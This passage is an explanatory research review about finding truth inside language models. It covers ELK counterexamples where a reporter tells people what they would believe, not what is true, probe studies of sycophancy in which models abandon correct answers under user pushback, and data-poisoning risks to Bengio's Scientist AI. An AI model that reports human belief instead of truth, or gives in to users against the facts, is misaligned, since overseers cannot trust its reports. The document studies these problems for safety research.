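If two reporters give the same answers in training, developers might still be able to tell them apart by how they compute those answers. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. The predictor normally computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes the final video, so the translator can answer earlier than the simulator, which needs the video.

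Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict either the truth or the human belief would say "safe" too early. Something similar can happen with text. If a manufacturer has decided to call a compound safe whatever the tests show, a model can predict that claim before it has any estimate of the compound's toxicity.

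They also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across similar situations. If the answers mention tampering when it is obvious but not in a nearly identical case where people would miss it, the reporter is probably simulating people. However, a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to whoever compares them. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center gives counterexamples to several further proposals.

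These counterexamples show only that a strategy could fail, because Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy with even one plausible failure. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists by this standard at perhaps 50 percent. *two challenges for elk* raises a more basic objection, that it is difficult to distinguish a system's beliefs from its other representations. A model of human text would probably represent both the truth and what people believe, and the two match on every question people answer correctly.

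## What have searches for truth inside language models found?

Searches that use labels have found directions inside language models that separate true statements from false ones. Searches without labels tend to find whatever is most prominent, which can be somebody's stated opinion. Both kinds of search use *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights define a *direction*, and the score rises as the activations move along it.

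### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. Since all the pairs differ in the same final word, CCS subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and treats the "No" texts likewise. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of this loss over all questions:

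[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The terms are 0.01 and 0.04 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 and 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

The loss is also zero if the probe is confidently wrong about every question, so it doesn't determine which answer means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better of the two possible labelings. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the right one without labeled examples, although, as with the mirror model, this works only if the meaning of "and" is fixed in advance.

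"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten data sets of questions with two possible answers. One model had been trained on most of the data sets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with correct labels.

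Another test bears more directly on the difference between truth and assertion. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question to induce more wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. So the activations still contained correct answers that the model no longer gave in its output. But the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

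### Why any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

The case for CCS depended on the assumption that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can be consistent. Let h be such a feature, with a value of 1 or 0 for each question, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. For n questions, 2ⁿ sets of answers therefore have a loss of 0, and in only one of those sets are the answers all correct.

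Their second theorem covers probes that output probabilities other than 0 and 1. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the one we want, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This reverses the answer but leaves the first term unchanged. The second term can change because it depends on the smaller probability. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the smaller probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this difference as an unintended bias toward low probabilities, and they prove the theorem for a symmetrical version of the loss.

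They call their result analogous to the 2019 theorem. In both cases a training objective gives right and wrong solutions the same score, so the choice between them depends on inductive bias. But the alternative factors in the 2019 theorem have to reproduce the whole distribution of the data, whereas an alternative to truth in CCS only has to take the opposite value when "Yes" becomes "No". It can be a yes/no feature, and it need not be independent of anything.

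The proof allows any function from texts to probabilities, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can find only features that can be read linearly from the activations. Truth might be the only prominent feature of that kind, so the theorem alone doesn't show that CCS fails in practice.

### The experiments with Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that ignore consistency, also picked up the random words.

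A more realistic version introduced a character named Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. CCS and the two standard methods all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Because her opinions were random, a probe that tracks them is right about the review only half the time.

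In a third version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer for that text. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. The standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were in the activations and the unsupervised methods missed them. It is less certain that the unsupervised methods found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

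Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic would not exclude them, just as the collapsed model passes logical tests when its source is consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that after the subtraction step removes the most salient difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

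### How a truth direction can form

Labels avoid the problem of choosing among consistent features if the model has a feature for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* explains how training on text could produce such a feature. In its artificial world, described earlier, a text with one correct statement is likely to contain another correct one.

A small network trained on such texts first memorizes which attribute goes with each subject, within about 1,000 training batches. A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. The network in effect subtracts the attribute it has just processed from the one it has memorized. When the statement is true, the two largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than when it is false. A normalization step then rescales the vectors to equal length, which turns the difference in length into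 a difference in direction.

Here, a statement counts as "true" if it gives the attribute most common for that subject in the training data. If most training texts repeated a handbook's misprint, the same mechanism would mark the misprint as true and the correct value as false.

The paper also offers weak evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In about 2,900 news articles, annotators marked 2.1 percent of events as certainly false, meaning that the article presents the event as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But an accurate article can say that a merger did not take place, so an event marked false is not necessarily an inaccurate assertion.

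The paper's tests on Llama-3-8B are more direct. A linear probe given labels for correct and altered statements about people's languages was over 95 percent accurate in the middle and late layers. Yet the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable when the statement followed false sentences than when it followed true ones. The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering toward "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

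### Do truth directions transfer?

A direction that represents truth in general should also work on kinds of statements it was not trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements are about where cities are, how many cities on a list are in a given country, and arithmetic. Their labels mark whether each statement is actually correct. Scores are AUROC values, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one.

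In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated sentences, the same probe scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but names a mismatched pair. From the middle layers on, the probe also handled negation.

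Counting was harder. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so those lists did produce some linear signal for truth, but in a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions for simple facts, making them almost orthogonal to those found without it.

Other transfers succeeded. A probe trained on sums and products such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked about correctness. With such a prompt, training on arithmetic with two operations also gave 0.96. Most of these equations rarely appear in writing, so it is hard to explain the transfer by how often each statement appeared in the language model's training text.

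This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can track more than what people say. But a direction for expert opinion would also have matched all the labels, because experts know basic geography and arithmetic.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. It also cautions that such probes may not measure truth.

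### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, lets researchers study cases where truth and assertion conflict. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions, and then objected, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 51.7 percent. Another language model judged whether each correct answer had been abandoned or kept, and these judgments were the labels for the probes.

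The probes detected this with up to 99.6 percent accuracy in Gemma. The examples include the models' replies, so the probes may have been partly detecting apologies such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" Steering worked best when applied to a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It reduced the share of abandoned answers to 34.4 percent in Gemma and 25.0 percent in Llama.

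The benefit was uneven on other question sets. For Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent on one set and from 52.4 to 51.5 percent on another. For Llama, it fell from 63.9 to 58.8 percent on the first and from 53.4 to 46.7 percent on the second. On the first set, however, a written instruction to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate slightly more, to 58.3 percent.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, where −1 means opposite and 0 means orthogonal. Steering toward truthfulness made Gemma more accurate before and after the objection, but the model still abandoned about the same share of its correct answers. The sycophancy direction is therefore not simply the truthfulness direction reversed.

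Every sycophantic example in this experiment both agrees with the user and ends in a wrong answer, so a probe could detect either. In two other data sets, the model always agrees with the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the user's preferred answer either contradicts or matches the one the model gives when the user expresses no preference. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares agreement with false claims to agreement with true ones. It keeps only facts that a small model judges correctly, since a model may otherwise agree because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

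| Data | Sycophantic example | Contrasting example | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Gives in and answers wrongly | Holds firm and answers correctly | Agreement and correctness |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Agrees against its own neutral answer | Agrees in line with its own neutral answer | Match with the neutral answer |
| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim | Correctness of the claim and of the reply |

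When the model always agrees with the user, the user's claim and the model's reply are either both right or both wrong. Separating agreement, the truth of the claim and the truth of the reply therefore requires cases where the model disagrees, both with users who are wrong and with users who are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels all four combinations of a right or wrong user and an agreeing or disagreeing model. For example, if the user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply of 5 is sycophantic agreement and a reply of 6 is correct disagreement. If the user says 6, a reply of 6 is genuine agreement.

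According to Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, that study found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise that could be steered independently. If so, the models must represent something about whether the user is right, since agreement alone cannot distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

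Baez and colleagues asked whether a model giving in to a user about facts resembles it giving in about opinions. In their factual examples, the model either accepts a false claim or continues to correct it. In the opinion examples, it either adopts the user's view or stays neutral. Each kind of sycophancy had 1,000 examples, half of them sycophantic. GPT-5 labeled the examples, and a human annotator agreed with 88 labels in a random sample of 100. The table gives AUROC values.

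| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for giving in about facts and giving in about opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues did not look for a truth direction, but the Gemma result suggests that its sycophancy direction mostly represents giving in, since an opinion has no correct answer for the model to contradict. In Llama, giving in about facts seems to differ from giving in about opinions, and the researchers could reduce sycophancy further by steering along both directions separately. A finding about truth and agreement in one model may therefore not hold in another.

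Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Training that rewards answers people prefer, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of factual questions, the base models, which had learned only to predict text, gave up correct answers at rates between 59.0 and 78.4 percent, compared with 42.6 to 67.9 percent for the finished models. But on opinions and personal advice, the finished models were more sycophantic than the base models.

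Text prediction is therefore enough to produce the behavior on factual questions. We would expect this from collapse, because continuing a conversation the way people might does not particularly favor keeping a correct answer.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe trained with labels shows that the activations contain enough information to match those labels, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. In Gemma, for example, probes on the multilayer perceptron layers detected sycophancy with up to 97.3 percent accuracy. Steering along the directions they found was meant to lower the share of answers the model abandoned, but raised it from 40.7 to 43.9 percent.

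Successful steering is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Suppose a layer stores a compound's toxicity t and a writer's slant s as separate numbers, and the model's answer is t + s. A probe trained on toxicity labels recovers t perfectly, and steering along t changes the answer, so t influences the output. But the answer is still what the writer would assert, because it includes s. To show that the answer gives the true toxicity, researchers would also have to change s and find that the answer stays the same.

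Genadi and colleagues found something like the first half of this pattern. Steering Gemma toward truthfulness improved its answers, so the direction can affect them, but the user's objection still affected them. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, the false sentences also lowered the probability of the correct answer, even though a probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly.

A separable truth direction would still be useful, because developers could read answers from a probe instead of the model's output. But those answers would depend on the labels used to train the probe, and labels for questions that people answer correctly fit human belief as well as they fit truth.

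### Sources in prompts and in training text

Developers can also tell a model where each claim comes from, rather than look for truth inside the finished model. Prompts offer an easy way to test whether models take this information into account. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a source's prediction and its stated accuracy. A source that is right 25 percent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random provides no information, because its chance of naming a given option is 0.25 if that option is correct and 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 if it isn't. A source that is never right rules out the option it names. Yet both models shifted substantially toward the predicted option when the stated accuracy was 25 percent, and also when it was 0 percent.

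Users may have a similar effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that if a false claim sways a model just as much when someone other than the user makes it, then part of what looks like deference to the user is a general response to claims in the prompt.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) put a reliable and an unreliable document in the prompt, asked models for a factual summary, and warned them to ignore untrustworthy documents. No model consistently favored the reliable document. Models that reason step by step before answering did much better, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then use it.

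Training experiments have had more favorable results. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, contradicted each other. The training data also included descriptions without a source, and the share of these that matched TechNews ranged from 50 to 100 percent. When one outlet matched the unsourced descriptions more often, the models learned to give that outlet's answers.

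Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tagged training text with random strings. In an initial round of fine-tuning, one kind of tag marked text that was useful for other training examples. In further fine-tuning, the models made more use of new text with that tag. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models and also appeared in models trained from scratch. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both results as inference, in which a model concludes that a source is reliable because the rest of the training data fits what it says.

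Models can therefore learn to use tags, but they learn what the tags mean from the rest of the data. Neither experiment trained a model on statements explicitly labeled as false, so neither shows whether the label alone would make a model disregard them.

In the experiment with the two outlets, "reliable" means only that an outlet agrees with the unattributed descriptions. Suppose a manufacturer's leaflet contradicts a laboratory report, and 90 percent of the unattributed text about the compound repeats the leaflet while the rest repeats the report. The leaflet then looks 90 percent reliable and the report 10 percent, regardless of which is correct. Tagging sources, as proposed in the Scientist AI design, helps a model find the truth only if the unattributed text is accurate.

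## Does the Scientist AI design supply what the theorem says is missing?

The Scientist AI design supplies some of the missing information but relies on an assumption for the hardest part. The 2019 theorem leaves two ways to recover hidden factors, supervision and a suitable inductive bias, and the design uses both. Its records of measurements, proofs and computations provide supervision. For claims that no such record covers, it uses a preference for compact explanations, which can favor the prevailing opinion as easily as the fact. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss the theorem, so the comparison and the calculations below are not theirs.

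### What goes into the training data

The design first turns raw sources into statements that are all true, a step called *contextualization*. Each record is either a factual observation (a measurement, computed result or proven statement) or a communication act with its source, venue and date.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record the true statement that the FAQ said this. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, and it should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Recording who said what also turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a statement that can be either, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

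In the disentanglement literature's terms, factual observations are labels. The source, venue and date are the kind of metadata that can partly replace labels when sources differ enough.

The number of labels depends on how strictly the designers define a fact. A toxicity test on rats measures how many rats died, not whether the compound is toxic to people, so under a strict definition most interesting claims have no label. But Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, even though they classify a scientific theory that somebody communicates as a communication act. If designers count every well-established conclusion as a fact, they get many more labels, but some of those labels record expert opinion.

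In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classifies even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, and he acknowledges that this leaves little training data in factual syntax.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. They ask that it treat a record as a communication act by default. They expect rare errors, which data checks and more cautious predictions should contain. They also don't want to build the Predictor from an existing language model, because the Predictor has to learn what factual syntax means from contextualized data.

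### How the design explains a claim

The Predictor works with a second component, the *Explainer*. When the data record that author A wrote x, the Explainer proposes a few hidden statements that might explain why A wrote it, such as "author A owns shares in the manufacturer". The Predictor then estimates the probability of each. The design requires that "x is true" always be among the proposed statements.

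The target of training is a Bayesian posterior whose prior covers every possible causal model of the world. Bengio and colleagues want this prior to be broad and neutral, for example by favoring models with shorter descriptions.

They then make three assumptions about the result:

- *Informative data*: the records eventually reveal as much about the causal structure of the world as all observable variables together could.
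- *Factual latent dominance*: the models that best explain the data typically give a central role to properties of the world other than communication acts.
- *Adequate semantics*: the trained Predictor takes the intended meaning of a statement into account.

They support the third assumption with *semantic anchoring*, the expectation that a variable gets its meaning from all the evidence it helps explain.

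| Part of the design | Kind | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual observations | Supervision | Values for measured, computed and proven statements | All other claims |
| Source, venue and date | Weak supervision | Differences between sources | Errors that all sources share |
| "x is true" as a required latent variable | Inductive bias | A separate variable for the truth | What that variable encodes |
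| Preference for short descriptions | Inductive bias | A choice among models that fit equally well | Whether the shortest model is right |
| Semantic anchoring | Inductive bias | A link between a variable and all related records | Whether the variable follows fact or opinion |
| Informative data | Assumption | Whatever observable variables can reveal | Claims that nobody can observe |
| Factual latent dominance | Assumption | A central role for properties of the world | Which properties |
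| Adequate semantics | Assumption | The intended meaning of factual syntax | Whether training achieves it |

### A variable named "x is true"

A variable named "x is true" need not encode whether x is true. Let π be the probability that a claim is true, a the probability that a source asserts a true claim, and b the probability that it asserts a false one. The model then predicts an assertion with probability

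πa + (1 − π)b

In the one-source example, three models contain the required variable and give the assertion the same probability, 0.34. The first is the original model (π = 0.3, a = 0.9, b = 0.1). In the second, the variable copies the assertion. In the third, a = b = 0.34 and π can take any value, so the source is equally likely to make the assertion whether the claim is true or false.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the requirement gives the Predictor a training signal about claims it never observes directly. The strength of this signal is a − b, the rate at which the prediction changes with π. This rate is 0.8 in the original model but 0 in the idle one, so training on this source's assertions would never correct π once the variable had become idle.

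The requirement also doesn't change the target of training. The posterior depends only on the prior and the records, and Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. With unlimited computation, the Predictor would therefore reach the same answers without the requirement. Having to consider whether x is true may help a learner with limited computation find a good explanation sooner, but it doesn't change which explanation is best.

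Describing a latent variable in a sentence may help more than just including it in the model. In Bengio's design, a variable gets its meaning from the sentence that describes it, whereas in most latent-variable models, he notes, the meaning comes from examples of the variable's values. If the model has learned from measurements what "compound A is toxic" means, it can interpret the same sentence about compound B, even if nobody has tested compound B.

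Factual observations also count against the mirror model. Each is true by definition, so a model that reversed true and false everywhere would contradict them. To avoid this, the model would have to reverse only the claims that have no factual record, and that exception would make its description longer.

When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the latent variables. He said he had arguments that their meaning shouldn't drift but could not completely rule out that it would. He suggested tests that compare the variables' meaning with the meaning an ordinary language model would give the same words. Such a test could reveal that "toxic" had come to mean "expensive". It would be less useful for detecting a variable that tracks opinions about toxicity rather than toxicity itself, because the ordinary model may also give the answers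 people tend to give.

### How ten sources compress

The argument from compression is that a single variable for the fact explains many assertions. Suppose ten sources each call a compound toxic or harmless, and both answers are equally common. A model that treats the assertions as unrelated needs one bit for each, or ten bits per compound.

Now add a shared yes/no variable that each source matches 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Stating the variable takes 1 bit. Recording whether a source matches it takes

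−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

on average, so the ten assertions take at most 1 + 10 × 0.47 ≈ 5.7 bits. (The exact figure is slightly lower because the ten assertions nearly always reveal the shared variable.) The saving is about 4.3 bits per compound. Over 1,000 compounds it comes to 4,300 bits, which could easily pay for the extra length of a model with such a variable.

The shared variable saves 4.3 bits whatever it stands for. If the sources are laboratories that tested the compound independently, the variable may be the compound's toxicity. If they are writers who looked the compound up in the same handbook, it is the handbook entry, and if they follow the prevailing opinion in their profession, it is that opinion.

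Suppose the sources follow the handbook, which is correct for 95 percent of compounds. A model could contain one variable for the handbook entry and another for toxicity. But toxicity affects the ten assertions only through the handbook entry, so the second variable would make the model longer without improving its predictions of the assertions.

A variable for toxicity becomes useful when a compound has more than one other record that depends on its toxicity. Suppose the handbook is right 95 percent of the time and a laboratory test is right 99 percent of the time. The test result agrees with the handbook in 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94.1 percent of cases. A model without a variable for toxicity can learn this percentage and predict a single test as well as any other model.

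Adding a variable for toxicity does help when each compound has two independent tests. When the handbook is wrong, both tests tend to contradict it, and a model with only the handbook variable does not account for this. It needs about 0.65 bits to encode the two results, compared with 0.44 for a model that also has the toxicity variable. The saving is 0.21 bits per compound, about a twentieth of what the handbook variable saves. If the toxicity variable made the model 1,000 bits longer, the savings would offset the added length only after nearly 5,000 compounds with two tests each.

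Besides laboratory tests, the additional records can include hospital admissions, dead fish downstream of a factory and the compound's chemical structure, which all depend on or help determine the compound's toxicity. Bengio and colleagues rely on this variety when they argue that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the evidence badly. Their argument is strong for subjects like toxicology but much weaker for a rumor about a private conversation, where the only records may be what people said about the conversation.

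The assumption of factual latent dominance isn't enough to separate what is true from what was said, because the prevailing opinion is also a fact. "Most chemists believe that compound C is toxic" describes the state of the world and is not a communication act. Bengio and colleagues point out that mental states can affect what people communicate. A model could therefore satisfy the assumption even if its most important variables described beliefs. The design needs a variable named "compound C is toxic" to describe the compound, and only the assumption of adequate semantics requires this.

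### Claims that nobody can observe

Some claims will never have a factual record. Bengio and colleagues include claims about people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs in this group, and say that the best we can usually do is infer their probability. Slant therefore largely belongs here too, as do many historical claims, such as whether a company's founder privately knew that its product was toxic.

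The assumption of informative data does not help with these claims. Formally, it requires that

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞

where Dₙ is the data set with n records, W is the causal model, O is the set of observable variables, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the limit, the data reveal everything about W that the observable variables can reveal. If two causal models imply the same distribution for every observable variable, the data satisfy the assumption without distinguishing them. Bengio and colleagues mention a harmless example. No data can show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way around.

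The same thing can happen with a source that comments only on unobservable claims. In the one-source example, a model in which the source is right 90 percent of the time fits the record as well as one in which it is right 70 percent of the time, but an asserted claim has a probability of 0.79 under the first model and 0.21 under the second. If the prior includes only these two models and treats them as equally likely, the claim's posterior probability is 0.50. If it favors the first model by 9 to 1, the probability is 0.74. More assertions from this source do not change either figure, so the answer will always depend on the prior.

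A preference for short descriptions could even favor a model that equates truth with assertion over one that separates them. If the first model is 10 bits shorter, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favors it by 1,024 to 1. Records that depend on whether a claim is true could overturn these odds, but without such records the odds never change.

The same preference can also help when the source comments on claims that someone has checked. If it was right about 90 percent of them, the shortest model applies that figure to all the source's claims, and so gives an unobservable claim a probability of 0.79. This is reasonable if the source is equally reliable in both cases, but a liar is less likely to be caught when nobody can check. Bengio and colleagues require that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operate behind past ones, but not that a source behave the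 same way whether or not anyone can check what it says.

The formal guarantee for unobservable claims covers statements about the posterior, such as "the posterior probability of this claim is between 0.7 and 0.8". Such a statement is true or false even if nobody can check the claim, because it depends only on the prior and the data. With enough computation, the Predictor should judge these statements correctly. In the example with a 9 to 1 prior, it would correctly say that the probability lies in this range. The guarantee does not cover whether 74 percent of such claims are true, and no experiment can test that if nobody can observe the claims.

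### When the Predictor should abstain

Bengio and colleagues say that when the evidence leaves the meaning of a factual statement unclear, the Predictor should return a calibrated, uncertain probability or the system should give no answer. They define *semantic coverage* as not confidently excluding the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it.

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of being harmful is above 1 percent, and "harmful" has two plausible readings. For one action, the probability is 0.1 percent under the first reading and 20 percent under the second. If the Predictor gives the first reading a weight of 90 percent and the second 10 percent, it estimates the risk at about 2.1 percent, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the Predictor used only the first reading, its estimate would be 0.1 percent and the guardrail would allow the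 action.

The design also aims for *epistemic caution*: the Predictor should rarely give a statement a high probability when the posterior does not. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior probability is below 0.9. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation, but they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. In practice, according to Bengio, the system may say that it doesn't know something it could have worked out, but people can trust it when it is confident.

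That trust is justified only to the extent that the posterior is accurate. Suppose the handbook is right about 95 percent of the compounds that laboratories have tested but only 80 percent of the untested ones, perhaps because tests led to corrections. A model that applies the first figure to all compounds assigns a probability of 0.95 to the handbook's claims about untested compounds, though only 80 percent of them are true. If the system abstains only below 0.9, it will answer. A more cautious prior might give equal weight to both figures, which lowers the probability to 0.875, and the system then abstains. Abstention therefore protects against a gap between tested and untested claims only if the prior gives enough weight to the possibility of such a gap.

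Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it follows the posterior and serves no other purpose. They acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient.

A shared mistake about meaning also matters for their safety theorem, which concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, for the harm to occur, would have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

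A single error in the meaning of "harmful" could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If the "harmful" variable matched what people usually say about such messages, and people usually call them supportive, the guardrail would approve every one. If this had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the probability of 10,000 errors would be at least 1 in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because training would not reward it and because it would usually conflict with paraphrases and logical relations between statements. However, a coherent opinion can be consistent with both. If the posterior follows the opinion, the resulting Predictor isn't dangerous by the theorem's definition, which measures danger by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

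### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise most of the paper's objections themselves. One is that factual syntax may not work in informal subjects, where nearly all records are communication acts. They reply that the required variable makes the Predictor estimate the truth of a claim even there, and that it learns what factual syntax means directly from scientific data. A scientific consensus would remain a hypothesis that competes with other theories on how well each fits the direct observations. They say factual latent dominance and adequate semantics are premises that builders must validate, because neither follows from the theory.

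Another objection is that some claims, such as "torture is wrong", may have no truth value. Bengio and colleagues reply that the statement "somebody said torture is wrong" is still true or false, whatever one thinks about ethics. Their guarantees of accuracy cover only claims with a definite truth value, and they do not promise convergence to moral truth. People therefore have to define harm for a guardrail, and Bengio says that definition should be a social choice.

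At Bengio's talk, another audience member worried that an adversary who knows about the two kinds of syntax could manipulate the training data. Bengio replied that text of uncertain accuracy would enter the data only as a claim from a particular source. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't stop attacks on the contextualization process or on the mix of training data. The compression example shows why the mix matters. If an adversary controls nine of ten apparently independent sources, the variable that best explains them is whatever the adversary wants people to believe.

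Bengio and colleagues also discuss eliciting latent knowledge. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarizes the aim as making the model's beliefs directly accessible through questions in ordinary language. To do this, the design expresses its explanations as statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might still hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and they say the problem is only partly solved.

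### Proposed tests and the evidence so far

Bengio and colleagues propose tests of their assumptions. Researchers could inspect the Explainer's hidden statements, compare answers about a claim with answers about someone's assertion of it, reword or translate questions, and look for contradictions. They could also test factual syntax on kinds of statements that appear in the training data mostly as communication acts.

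The table shows how three possible meanings of "x is true" would do on such tests. The last row adapts the comparison between claims and assertions to expert opinion.

| Test | One source's claim | Prevailing opinion | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer after rewording or translation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No contradictions between related claims | Passes if the source is consistent | Passes if the opinion is consistent | Passes |
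| "x" and "this source says x" can get different answers | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "x" and "most experts say x" can get different answers | Passes if the source sometimes disagrees with experts | Fails | Passes |

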